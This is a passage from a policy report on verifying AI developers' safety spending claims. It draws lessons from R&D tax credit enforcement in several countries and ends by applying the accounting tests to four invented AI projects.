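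| Aim | The main reason for the budget, and what the budget holder would have funded without the safety aim | Before the work starts | Nothing |
| Open question | What people already know, and what they do not | Before the work starts | Nothing |
| Experiment | The alternatives, how researchers will compare them, and later the results | Before each major test, then as results arrive | The tests that ran and their scores |
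| Staff time | Shares for research, direct supervision and support | Monthly | Very little |
| Compute | Chip-hours, dates and cost | Continuously | Almost everything |
| Cost without the safety work | The planned cost of a mixed project before safety researchers change it | Before the run | The actual cost, for comparison |
| Later use | Any change of aim, and any use in capabilities work | When it happens | Some uses of the same code, data or model |

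The budget holder should sign the aim, because the main-purpose test classifies the work by her purpose. The lead researcher should sign the open question and the results. The record should also identify who wrote the text, as in Canada. For routine safety work, such as running a proven monitor, the developer could leave the open question and experiment fields blank.

The IRS objects to claims that only repeat the law, and the same objection applies to records of safety work. "This project will make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm" proves nothing because it could be written about any safety project. In a better entry, researchers would write that they do not know whether a lie detector trained on one model works on another, and that they will abandon the method if it catches fewer than half of the second model's lies. An outsider could later check whether they ran that test and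 what they did about the result.

Some safety records would be dangerous to publish, such as a description of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack. Canada has a sensible procedure for research that a federal agency has classified for national security. The company withholds the technical description, files the rest of the form, and explains in a letter that the description is available on request. An AI developer could likewise publish a project's cost and general aim and reserve the details for a reviewer with the right clearance.

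### Why a log shows use but not purpose

AI developers can document their research more easily than a flour mill or a shipyard can, because computers carry out much of it and can log it as it happens. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose for compute disclosures would provide almost all the information needed for the compute field. They could also show that a test ran on the date the researchers gave, or that a product team later loaded a tool built by the safety team.

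Logs are much less useful for measuring staff time. If an AI agent runs 200 experiments overnight on a researcher's instructions, the log will show a lot of activity, but the researcher may have spent only ten minutes on the experiments.

Logs also show very little about purpose. For example, the two teams that each trained a model to find security holes had different aims, but their logs could be nearly identical.

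Attaching a "safety" label to each job does not solve this. Suppose a researcher labels a job that uses 500 chips for 20 hours, at $2 per chip-hour. The log is good evidence that the job used 10,000 chip-hours and cost $20,000, and that she added the label before it started, but the log cannot show whether she chose the right label.

Logs are more useful for showing that a stated purpose is false than for confirming that it is true. If a developer describes a project as a study of deception but every test in the log measures programming ability, the developer needs to explain the mismatch. The budget request may be even more revealing, because its writer was trying to persuade a manager and not an outside reviewer. If the writer promised higher programming scores and never mentioned deception, that would be strong evidence against the stated aim.

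A developer could also use one of its own models to write a convincing safety explanation for every job, months after the work and with almost no effort. Good writing would then be very weak evidence. The date of writing would matter more, so the system should lock each entry and keep every earlier version. A dishonest developer could still generate false aims in advance, but a manager would have to sign them, and a reviewer could interview her about any of those projects.

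## Who decides doubtful cases

An interview is useful only if the reviewer understands the answers. Someone who has never trained a model will struggle to tell whether a question about lie detectors was still open when a project began. Tax systems have given the job of deciding doubtful cases to several kinds of people, including companies' own experts, tax officers, government scientists, auditors and judges.

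### The competent professional as a witness

The competent professional in the UK rules is an imaginary person, so in a dispute the company usually presents a real one, who explains what the field knew when the project started and why that was not enough. The witness often worked on the project, so they probably understand it best but also have an interest in calling it research.

Get Onbord Ltd's tribunal case shows how much can depend on one such witness. The company was developing AI software to automate "know your client" checks, in which financial firms verify a new customer's identity and assess the risk of doing business with them. HMRC refused its claim for tax relief. According to Taxation's *Application satisfied tests for research and development* (2024), HMRC called the work "impressive" but said it did not advance overall knowledge or capability. The company appealed to the First-tier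 Tribunal, where most UK tax appeals begin, and won in 2024.

Its main witness was a former director, Mr Cahill. According to ICAEW's *Software company wins R&D tax relief case* (2024), he was not a software developer and had no formal qualifications in the field, but he had spent more than 25 years building models for investment banks, had written code himself and had directed the company's research. The tribunal accepted him as a competent professional.

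HMRC seems to have objected to the project mainly because it used existing code and technologies. Cahill replied that by this reasoning no software could ever be research, because every project uses existing algorithms. The tribunal agreed that the guidelines do not require "complete novelty". An appreciable improvement to an existing process can count, so not every part of the solution has to be new. By the same reasoning, a new method of detecting deception could be research even if the team built it from standard software.

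The officer responsible for the case, Mr Umar, gave evidence for HMRC. He had no experience in technology and had never handled a software claim. He had consulted HMRC's in-house software developers, but did not know their credentials or whether they knew anything about client checks. The tribunal found him honest, but said his evidence was "of no real help".

This mattered because of the burden of proof. A company that claims the relief has to prove that it qualifies, and that burden stayed with Get Onbord throughout. But RPG Crouch Chapman, an accounting firm, notes that the evidential burden, meaning the need to produce evidence on a point, can shift during a case. Once Get Onbord had given a credible account of its research, supported by a competent professional, HMRC needed evidence to answer it and had none. Ryan's *Get Onbord Ltd*, a tax adviser's commentary, traces this reasoning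 to *Wood v Holden*, an earlier tax case. Ryan's statement that the burden "ultimately fell with HMRC" is too strong, because the company could still have lost if Cahill had been vague or unconvincing, even though HMRC had no expert.

The ruling is good evidence that a tax authority needs more than its own opinion to rebut a qualified witness. It is weaker evidence that the software was an advance, since the tribunal heard no independent expert who disagreed with Cahill. The ruling sets no legal precedent. Flame Tree, a publishing company, lost a similar appeal partly because it could not prove that a competent professional had been involved. HMRC has continued to win cases under the same guidelines, including *Beer Express Ltd v HMRC* (First-tier Tribunal, 2026).

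### Criticism of HMRC's expertise

Tax advisers had complained about HMRC's technical judgement before this case. Greene writes in *What does it take to prove an R&D tax relief claim* that HMRC all too often says it has consulted "internal specialists" and is not satisfied, whatever the company does next. ACCA's *A new dawn for R&D in software development* argues that HMRC gives little or no weight to the company's expert. HMRC's officers instead read a description of the project and decide for themselves whether it is an advance, in effect acting as the competent professionals.

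Greene represents taxpayers in disputes, and many of the other critics earn money from claims, so they have reason to complain. But their account of the Get Onbord case matches the tribunal's.

HMRC's answer is partly that its officers can consult in-house specialists. That is reasonable only if someone can say who the specialists are and what they know. In 2024 the government also announced an expert advisory panel to inform HMRC about new research in fields such as technology and life sciences and help keep its guidance up to date. The panel should improve the guidance, but it does not give HMRC an expert witness for each disputed claim.

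HMRC has a better case than its critics allow. It receives claims from every field of science and technology and cannot employ a specialist in each. It had also found a high error rate in past claims, so simply trusting companies' experts would have been expensive.

### Technical reviewers in Canada and Australia

At the Canada Revenue Agency, research and technology advisors with scientific or technical training decide whether work qualifies, and separate financial reviewers check the costs. An advisor can question a company's engineers directly and assess the answers without passing them to an unnamed colleague.

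Australia divides these decisions between two bodies. Industry Innovation and Science Australia, a government board that the industry department supports, decides whether activities qualify, and its findings bind the Australian Taxation Office. The tax office decides whether the company spent what it says it did on those activities.

| Country | Who judges the research | Who judges the costs | Where a company can appeal outside the agency |
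|---|---|---|---|
| UK | An HMRC officer, sometimes with in-house advice | HMRC | First-tier Tribunal |
| United States | An IRS examiner, sometimes with an IRS engineer | The IRS examiner | Tax Court or another federal court |
| Canada | A research and technology advisor | A financial reviewer | Tax Court of Canada |
| Australia | The innovation board, through the industry department | The tax office | Administrative Review Tribunal |

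Dividing the work makes sense for AI safety too. Someone who can judge an experiment on deception may not know what a developer should charge for a chip-hour, and an accountant may know the charge but be unable to judge the experiment. But some questions need both kinds of knowledge. If a safety team tests copies of a commercial model, for example, an accountant cannot work out the extra cost without knowing which parts of the training run the experiment needed, so the two reviewers would have to work on that case together.

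Technical reviewers do not make the final decision in any of these countries. In the Moreton case, over the clean-up of the coal gas plant, a tribunal ruled mostly against Australia's innovation body. A company that disagrees with a Canadian advisor can eventually appeal to a judge, who will probably know less science than the advisor but does not work for the agency that made the decision.

### Rulings before the claim

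A company can sometimes find out before it claims whether an activity qualifies. Australia's innovation board can issue an advance finding, which binds the tax office and can cover the current income year and the next two.

The UK has long offered advance assurance to small companies claiming for the first time, but few have used it. In May 2026, HMRC began a trial that lets small and medium-sized companies ask about particular aspects of a claim before filing it. In its November 2025 budget, Canada's federal government announced an optional approval process to begin in April 2026. The Canada Revenue Agency would decide whether a project qualified before the company filed its claim. If the agency then needed to review the costs of an approved project, it would aim to finish in 90 days instead of 180.

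Early rulings are especially useful when a company has to decide whether it can afford a project. They also reduce hindsight bias, because the reviewer does not yet know whether the experiment worked. However, the reviewer can judge only the plan. If a developer got approval for 20 experiments on deception but ran two of those and 18 on programming instead, the ruling should not protect the programming experiments.

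An advance ruling would suit a large AI training run that includes a safety experiment, because the developer and an outside reviewer could agree on what the run would cost without the experiment before either knew the final bill. Advance rulings would be less suitable for small projects. If a safety team starts 300 projects a year and each ruling takes a reviewer two days, the rulings would take 600 working days a year, or nearly three people's full-time work. A three-year ruling could also remain in force long after researchers have answered the question it covers, which may take them only months.

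### Audited research costs in the United States

The IRS lets some large companies avoid much of the argument by starting from their audited US accounts. Under a directive issued in 2017 and later revised, a company with at least $10 million in assets can take the research costs in those accounts and subtract any that the tax credit does not cover. If it follows the directive's method, IRS examiners accept the result as qualifying research costs.

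Suppose a company's audited accounts show $900 million of research. The company subtracts $250 million for work done abroad and $100 million for buildings, equipment and other costs that do not qualify, which leaves $550 million. Examiners can check these subtractions, but they do not question whether each project was research. If the company claims another $80 million that its accounts did not treat as research, examiners can examine that amount in the usual way.

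This saves both sides a lot of work, and the company prepared the original figure for investors, not for the tax claim. But the accounting and tax definitions differ, so the IRS presumably accepts some costs that it might have rejected if it had reviewed each project.

The directive would transfer only partly to AI safety. Audited accounts could supply a reliable total for research spending, which would stop a developer from choosing whatever total made its safety share look largest, but they would not show how much went to safety, because accounting rules do not define safety work. Auditors also look for errors large enough to matter to investors. If an auditor tolerated a 2% error in a $5 billion research budget, that $100 million could be more than the developer spends on safety.

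### Who could judge a safety claim

In AI, most of the people who understand the work best are employed by the developers, used to be, or hope to keep working with them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the top companies. One example is METR. A lead investigator of an OpenAI security incident is married to someone who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR says that it takes no money from frontier developers and that the board appointment came after the investigation ended.

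These ties do not show that anyone's judgement was biased. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that people from the developers are well suited to evaluate models. Excluding everyone with a connection might leave only reviewers like Mr Umar, who are independent but unable to assess the evidence.

Elon Musk has suggested that developers in the US and China review each other's models. Rivals would have the expertise and a reason to object to inflated claims. But a developer would be reluctant to show a competitor its unpublished research, and two developers might be lenient with each other.

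In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise matching every role in the development team, and that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. But he worries that auditors who work alongside a company's staff will become their friends. Law professor Lilian Edwards calls such an arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

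Access to people matters even more for checking a spending claim than for testing a model, because logs contain very little evidence of purpose.

A state body with its own scientists, like Canada's, would probably be the best judge of doubtful cases. It could hire developers' former staff but keep them away from their old employers' claims for a few years, and have accountants check the costs. Until such a body exists, a developer could let an outside panel choose which projects to review and publish any disagreement. If the panel thought a $30 million project was mainly product work, readers would see both the developer's total for safety spending and a total $30 million lower.

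The rule on evidence in *Get Onbord* works when the other side has a fair chance to find an expert and reply. When a developer publishes a safety spending claim, there is usually no other side, so under this rule the panel would always accept the account of the developer's own researcher. The panel should therefore assign someone to argue that the project does not count as safety work.

### The auditors in the White House accord

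Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to appoint outside auditors, though these auditors would not decide what counts as AI safety work. On 29 September 2026 the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

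In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. But no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

The auditors do not appear to be required to check spending claims. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's instruction that they assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could find that a misuse filter works well without checking what it cost or whether the developer had counted product research as safety work.

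The audits could still help check spending claims indirectly. If a developer reported spending $40 million on monitoring all its AI agents and the auditor found that the monitors covered only half of them, readers would have good reason to question the figure. The companies could also ask the auditors to check spending, but they would first need to agree on what counts as safety work.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could assess controls that it had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the criticism seems right. A similar conflict would arise if a consultant helped a developer classify its projects and then certified the total.

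OpenAI's first outside assessments give some idea of how narrow the work may be. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that OpenAI presents this as meeting its commitments under the accord, which he finds plausible, but he considers it much less than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September.

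A researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

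These limits may be tolerable for testing a monitor, but they would be a serious problem for checking a spending claim, because a manager who thought her project was mislabeled would have to say so with her employer's knowledge.

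## Whether a rewarded label draws in relabelled spending

How often companies mislabel their work depends partly on what the label is worth. If a category brings money, a company can do more of the work that belongs in it, or it can relabel existing spending without changing the work. Both raise the reported total by the same amount for each dollar added to the category. Experience with research tax reliefs shows that companies do both.

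### Chinese companies at a tax threshold

The most detailed evidence comes from China, where some companies could lower the tax rate on all their profits by reporting slightly more research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies InnoCom, a programme that taxes certified high-tech companies at 15%. The standard rate has been 25% since 2008. To qualify after that year, a small company had to spend 6% of its sales on research, a medium-sized one 4% and a large one 3%. Companies also had to meet other conditions, such as employing enough graduates, and pass a special audit.

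Suppose a large company has sales of 1 billion yuan, a profit of 100 million and research spending of 25 million, or 2.5% of sales. If it reports another 5 million of research spending, it reaches 3% and its tax falls from 25 million to about 15 million. Spending the 5 million on real research would pay off even if the research led to no discoveries. But relabelling 5 million yuan of office salaries as research would save the same tax at almost no cost, unless the authorities noticed.

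Chen and colleagues used tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Companies clustered at the threshold for their own size and not at the other two. Before 2008, large foreign-owned companies already paid low tax rates, so they had little need of the programme and showed no such clustering. After they lost those low rates, they began to cluster at 3% too. This is strong evidence that the tax cut caused the clustering.

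The researchers could look for relabelling because Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, along with costs such as office salaries and business travel. A company that relabels other administrative spending as research will therefore report more research and less of everything else under that heading. Other administrative expenses did drop sharply at each threshold. For large companies the drop was 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. The researchers found no similar drop in other kinds of cost, and no sign that companies had misreported their sales.

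Companies that choose to qualify may differ from those that don't, so the relabelled share can't be calculated from the drop in expenses alone. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company decides whether to reach the threshold, and how much to rely on real research or relabelling to do so. Its choice depends on how much it gains from research, how costly it is to expand research, and the likely penalty for misreporting. They adjusted the model until it reproduced the main patterns in the data, including the clustering and the drop in expenses. From this they estimated that companies had relabelled 24.2% of the research they reported.

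Some of that may be innocent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a company might really have moved money from administration to research, or started to count research it had previously overlooked. The true share would then be lower.

In *Tax Incentives for Research & Development*, Rao and Simcoe consider the estimate a likely upper bound for countries with weaker tax incentives and better auditing. They add that Agrawal and colleagues, using a similar approach, could not rule out zero relabelling.

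There is some evidence of relabelling in the United States, where Laplante, Skaife and colleagues found in 2019 that companies exploit ambiguity in the rules for the research tax credit to classify indirect costs as research. An AI developer could similarly charge part of the cost of its legal department or office security to its safety team.

Rao and Simcoe also cite evidence that US companies respond to the credit by raising qualifying research spending more than other research spending. The companies may be choosing different projects or describing the same projects differently.

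### Random checks in the UK

The UK results make it harder to treat the Chinese figure as an upper bound. HMRC had estimated that error and fraud took 3.6% of the research relief for 2020–21. It then examined a random sample of claims by small and medium-sized companies in detail, and its estimate for the same claims rose to 16.7%, or £1.13 billion, as ICAEW reported. For the scheme for small and medium-sized companies alone, the rate rose from 5.5% to 24.4%, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023). The estimates probably rose so much because a random sample includes claims that nobody had any reason to suspect.

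HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) reports that in a second sample, covering the following year, about half of the claims were at least partly wrong. In 30% of claims there was no qualifying research, and in another 21% there was some research but the company had claimed too much. Fewer than 10% showed signs of fraud, so most of the errors apparently came from carelessness or misunderstanding.

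Paid advisers may explain some of the relabelling. HMRC gives the invented example of a small restaurant whose adviser persuades it to claim R&D tax relief for developing recipes. The restaurant receives £4,000 and pays the adviser £1,600. A year later it has to return the whole £4,000 with interest.

Error rates varied widely. Among companies claiming for the first time, 64% of the value was wrong, compared with 21% for the others. The figure was 91% in accommodation and catering and 15% in manufacturing. It was 12% for claims based on more than £1 million of spending and 53% for those based on £50,000 to £75,000.

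The government then tightened the rules. Companies had to describe their projects and name a responsible officer. HMRC stopped paying the relief directly to advisers in most cases, and increased its research compliance staff from about 100 people to over 500. The estimates have since fallen a lot.

| Year | Scheme for small and medium-sized companies | Scheme used mainly by large companies | Both schemes |
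|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 24.4% | 3.6% | 16.7% (£1,127 million) |
| 2021–22 | 25.8% | 4.6% | 17.6% (£1,337 million) |
| 2022–23 | 14.7% | 3.3% | 9.9% (£759 million) |
| 2023–24 | 11.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% (£493 million) |

The National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, reported the 2022–23 total as a revised estimate. The split between the schemes comes from *HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2024/2025*, a summary by the consultancy ABGI UK. The 2023–24 figures are from HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026).

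The years are not perfectly comparable, because HMRC changed how it assigns spending to years and, for 2023–24, how it estimates errors by large companies. The 11.1% estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% range of 7.4% to 15.5%, and HMRC says it is not statistically different from the previous year's rate. The fall from about a quarter is too large to dismiss, but several changes happened close together and nobody can say how much each contributed. The National Audit Office still qualified its opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts, partly because of error and fraud in research relief.

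Error and fraud is a broader category than relabelling because it covers every kind of mistake. But HMRC's example of a common error is a company claiming for spending that was not part of qualifying research, which is in effect relabelling, even if the company meant no harm.

HMRC's staff also decided which of the sampled claims were wrong, and they can be mistaken, as they were about Get Onbord's software. A small company might well give up £4,000 of relief it was entitled to because an appeal would cost more. The true error rates may therefore be somewhat lower.

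### Valid claims that companies may have dropped

Stricter enforcement can also discourage companies that do real research. When the first UK results came out, the Chartered Institute of Taxation, the professional body for tax advisers, urged in *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023) that action against errors should not harm genuine claims.

The number of claims by small and medium-sized companies then fell by about 23%, from 71,905 for 2021–22 to 55,325 for 2022–23. HMRC found that the value of claims fell most among companies that had spent less than £20,000, and in sectors such as hospitality and the arts, where it expects little research. This suggests that many of the claims no longer being made were bad ones.

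But some of the claims that companies stopped making were probably valid. In the second random sample, about half of the claims of that size were fully correct, so about half of the dropped claims would have been valid if the companies that stopped were typical. Companies with weak claims had more reason to stop, so the real share is presumably lower, but nobody seems to have measured it.

Checks are also unpleasant for honest companies. In 2023–24 HMRC checked 17% of claims, up from 10% the year before. The average check took 246 days, and 23% of checks led to no adjustment. HMRC upheld 207 complaints about its research checks that year, up from 67 the year before. A company that expects £5,000 of relief could reasonably decide that claiming isn't worth the trouble.

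### Baselines and consistent definitions

Governments have also tried to reward only new work. If a company would have spent $100 million on research anyway and a credit persuades it to spend $110 million, only the last $10 million is new. A credit on spending above the $100 million baseline could in principle encourage the company as much as a credit on all $110 million, at a much lower cost to taxpayers, but nobody knows what the company would have spent without the credit.

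When Congress created the US credit in 1981, it set each company's baseline at its average research spending over the previous three years, or half the current year's spending if that was higher. This baseline is easy to calculate but can almost cancel the reward. Suppose a company always spends more than its baseline but less than twice as much, and adds $30 million of research in a single year. At the original rate of 25%, it gets an extra $7.5 million in credit. But the $30 million also raises its baseline by $10 million in each of the next three years, which reduces its credit by $2.5 million each year. These reductions total $7.5 million, so the company gains only the use of the money in the meantime.

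Rao and Simcoe note that some companies faced a negative rate. This could happen to a company that was below its baseline this year but expected to be above it later, because extra research would earn it nothing now and reduce its future credits.

Congress replaced the moving average in 1989 with a baseline tied to a company's research spending as a share of its sales from 1984 to 1988. This removed the penalty for expanding research, but the old figures became less relevant as companies merged or changed their business. The simplified credit that many companies now use returns to a three-year average but subtracts only half of it. At this credit's 14% rate, the company in the example would gain $4.2 million at first and lose $2.1 million over the next three years.

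Any baseline also gives a company a reason to change its definition of research between years. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on research and $20 million a year on technicians whose work it has never counted as research. If it starts to count the technicians, its reported research spending rises to $120 million. With a 20% credit on spending above its $100 million baseline, it would collect $4 million without doing any new work.

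US law therefore requires a company to calculate its research costs for the baseline years on the same basis as for the year of the claim, even if it is too late to amend the old tax returns. The company can count the technicians only if it also counts them in the earlier years. Both figures then become $120 million, and the $4 million disappears. The company needs records of what the technicians did years ago, when it had no plan to claim for them.

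The rule would be just as useful for AI safety, especially for the tax credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, which requires a developer to spend more on safety than it did the year before. Suppose a developer reports $40 million of safety spending one year and $70 million the next, but the second figure includes $25 million for training that it used to call product research. If it spent $20 million on the same training in the first year, the consistent figures are $60 million and $70 million, so its safety spending grew by about 17%, not 75%.

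### Whether credits raise real research

Companies appear to respond to research credits by doing more research as well as by relabelling, which makes relabelling a much weaker argument against the credits. All the company-level studies that Rao and Simcoe reviewed found that credits raise research spending. Two earlier surveys suggest that a 1% fall in the cost of research raises research spending by about 1%, and that each dollar of lost tax produces about a dollar of research. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the US credit raises research by between 8.6% and 34.3%, depending on how strongly companies respond to cost.

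Small companies seem to respond more to the credit than large ones do. In a study of 14 countries, Appelt and colleagues found that a 1% fall in the cost of research raised research by 1.4% at small companies but only 0.5% at large ones. One likely reason is that small companies find it harder to borrow for research, so the credit lets them do projects they could not otherwise afford.

Most of this evidence concerns companies' reported spending, which relabelling can inflate. Rao and Simcoe observe that studies using tax records tend to find larger effects, and suggest that these records measure research more accurately. The larger effects could also arise because companies relabel most on tax forms, where relabelling earns them money.

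The evidence on results is therefore more convincing. Rao and Simcoe report that patents generally increase with research spending, and a company cannot get a patent by relabelling office salaries as research. In China, Chen and colleagues estimated that doubling real research raised a company's productivity by 9%. They concluded that even a programme with much relabelling could be worth its cost if other companies learned a modest amount from the research.

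Even real spending may buy less research than it appears to. When scientists and engineers are scarce, companies competing for them may mostly raise their pay. This could easily happen in AI safety, where experienced researchers are in short supply. A developer that gave 20 safety researchers an extra $1 million each would report $20 million more safety spending for the same work.

### Rewards for AI safety spending

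The exact percentages from China and the UK should not be applied to AI developers. Companies that train frontier models are large, unlike a small restaurant with a persuasive adviser, and HMRC's illustrative estimate of the error rate for large companies in 2025–26 is only 1.3%. But HMRC reviews every research claim by a large business, while nobody reviews safety spending claims. Developers are also new to such claims, and first-time claimants did worst in the UK sample.

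The Chinese result is most relevant if a law sets a minimum. Suppose developers had to spend 10% of their research budget on safety to qualify for lighter regulation. A developer with a $1 billion budget and $85 million of safety spending would need another $15 million, and the cheapest way to get there would be to relabel part of a mixed-purpose project. A developer with the same budget and only $20 million of safety spending would have to relabel $80 million, which someone would probably notice. Inspectors should therefore look especially hard at developers just above the minimum.

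The Chinese study's statistical method would not work for AI safety spending, because there are far too few frontier developers for any clustering to be visible. But the same kind of drop in other spending could show up within a single company. If safety spending rose by $40 million while product research fell by $40 million, and the same people were still running the same experiments, relabelling would be the obvious explanation. A developer that published only its safety total would hide this, so it should publish its other research spending too.

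When the reward is reputation, there is usually no fixed threshold to meet, though a round number in a public promise, such as OpenAI's 20%, can have a similar effect. The gain is harder to measure than a tax cut and may be smaller, but relabelling is also less risky because nobody can demand anything back. It is hard to say which difference matters more. A developer seeking reputation also has little reason to prefer real work over relabelled work when outsiders cannot tell them apart, and often they can't. *Safetywashing* found that improved scores on safety tests may reflect only a more capable model.

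For the same reason, the evidence that tax credits increase real research only weakly supports praising developers for the safety spending they claim. Unlike praise, a tax credit pays part of the cost of each additional experiment. A developer may get just as much praise for a well-written announcement. The evidence would apply better to a subsidy for safety research, though large companies responded least to the tax credits.

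The UK's random checks of R&D tax relief claims are probably the most useful precedent, because they would work whatever the reward is. HMRC's estimate of error and fraud more than tripled once it examined claims at random, and outsiders who checked only suspicious-looking safety projects might be misled just as badly.

However, enforcement would need some restraint because safety spending claims are mostly voluntary. An AI developer that finds the checks too burdensome can stop publishing its safety spending, whereas a British company that stops claiming research relief loses money.

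## Four AI projects put through the tests

A developer could report from $0 to $160 million of safety spending on the same four projects, depending on which test it used. Project A trains a chat model on people's ratings, B is an interpretability tool, C is a classifier that blocks misuse, and D is a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. The projects and their costs are invented.

| Project | Cost | What the money pays for |
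|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | $30 million on reducing harmful answers, $50 million on helpfulness, $20 million on shared costs |
| B | $10 million | $6 million on building a tool to look for deception, $4 million on adapting it for the engineers who train models |
| C | $40 million | $4 million on developing the classifier, $36 million on running it for a year |
| D | $10 million | $2 million on devising new tests, $8 million on running established ones on a new model |

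Some tests need more information, so suppose that experiments account for $27 million of A's $30 million for reducing harmful answers, $5 million of the $6 million for building B, and all of the development money for C and D.

Suppose also that a developer with no concern about serious harm would still have spent $88 million on A, to please its customers, and $15 million on a basic version of C, because business clients demand one. It would not have built B or run D, and its engineers would have spent their $4 million on another tool.

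The table shows how much each test counts as safety spending, in millions of dollars. A cell has two figures when the result depends on how the developer interprets the rule, and the totals use the first.

| Test | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD's five criteria, plus a safety aim | 30 | 6 | 4 | 10 or 2 | 50 |
| Experiments on a safety question | 27 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 38 |
| Main purpose | 0 | 6 | 40 | 10 | 56 |
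| Apportionment | 37.5 | 6 | 40 | 10 | 93.5 |
| 80% threshold on the whole project | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% threshold with shrink-back | 30 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 42 |
| Incremental cost | 12 | 6 | 25 | 10 or 2 | 53 |
| List of safety topics | 100 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 160 |
| Capability-effect rule | 0 | 0 | 40 | 10 or 0 | 50 |

Four of the totals are between $50 million and $56 million, but this is mostly a coincidence. Under the OECD criteria, $30 million of the $50 million total comes from project A, which adds nothing under the capability-effect rule. Under that rule, $40 million of the $50 million total comes from the classifier, and the OECD criteria exclude most of that $40 million.

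### Project A: training on people's ratings

The tests' results differ most for project A because the same training serves both safety and the product. A topic list includes all $100 million, since training a model to follow human preferences is a standard alignment topic, but the capability-effect rule excludes the full amount because the training also makes the model more useful.

Apportionment assigns $37.5 million to safety. The developer spent $80 million directly on the two aims, of which $30 million, or three eighths, went on reducing harmful answers. Safety therefore gets three eighths of the $20 million in shared costs, or $7.5 million. Dividing the shared costs in this proportion is only an assumption. If the raters spent equal time on both aims, an even split might be fairer, and the safety total would be $40 million.

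Project A clearly fails an 80% threshold for safety experiments. Safety experiments make up 27% of the project's cost, and adding all of the shared costs would raise that to only 47%. The part that reduces harmful answers passes on its own, because safety experiments make up $27 million of its $30 million cost, or 90%. Shrinking back to that part therefore counts the full $30 million.

The main-purpose test counts none of the spending as safety work, even if the $30 million part of the project has its own budget. Without the safety aim, the developer would have cut only $12 million from the project. Even if the whole cut came from that part, it would be 40% of its budget, less than the half that the test requires. The developer would have spent the other $18 million anyway, because customers don't want a chatbot that insults them or gives dangerous advice.

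The $12 million is also the incremental cost, and it is the best measure of what the developer gave up for safety. The $30 million is a better measure of how much work went into reducing harm.

Real projects may be harder to divide than this one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier models mostly learned to refuse requests they judged harmful and comply with the rest. The new method bases training rewards on the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, the model loses reward for unsafe answers, in proportion to their severity, and gains reward for helpful ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on requests that could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and it was also substantially more helpful.

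If a developer used a single reward for both aims, it might not have separate budgets of $30 million and $50 million. All $100 million would then be a shared cost, with no direct spending from which to calculate the three-eighths share. The developer could estimate the incremental cost of safety by pricing a training run that rewarded only helpfulness, but that run might cost almost as much. Reporting the project as mixed-purpose, without a safety share, would probably be more honest.

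### Project B: an interpretability tool

Most of the tests count $5 million or $6 million for project B, because the developer built the tool for safety and only later paid to adapt it. They differ mainly in whether the later use changes the classification.

Under a strict capability-effect rule, the tool counts as safety work until engineers use it to fix a training run, after which none of its cost counts. Apportionment has a similar problem if the developer divides the cost by hours of use. If engineers account for three quarters of those hours, only $2.5 million of the $10 million counts as safety spending. The safety team would then report less spending because other people found its tool useful. Dividing the cost by what each sum paid for makes more sense here, since the engineers' interest does not change why the developer spent the first $6 million.

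Interpretability work is already used both for safety and for improving products. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is one of OpenAI's outside assessors and also works with companies that want to understand and improve their own models. If OpenAI paid for the assessment, that would be safety spending, but a payment to find out why a product performed badly would not be, even if Goodfire used the same software.

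### Project C: a classifier that blocks misuse

Project C may be the most valuable of the four, although nine tenths of its cost is not research. The two research tests and the shrink-back rule count only the $4 million spent developing the classifier. The main-purpose test counts all $40 million, because without its concern about serious harm the developer would have spent only $15 million, less than half as much. Incremental cost counts the $25 million difference. The capability-effect rule counts all $40 million, because blocking bad requests does not make a model more capable.

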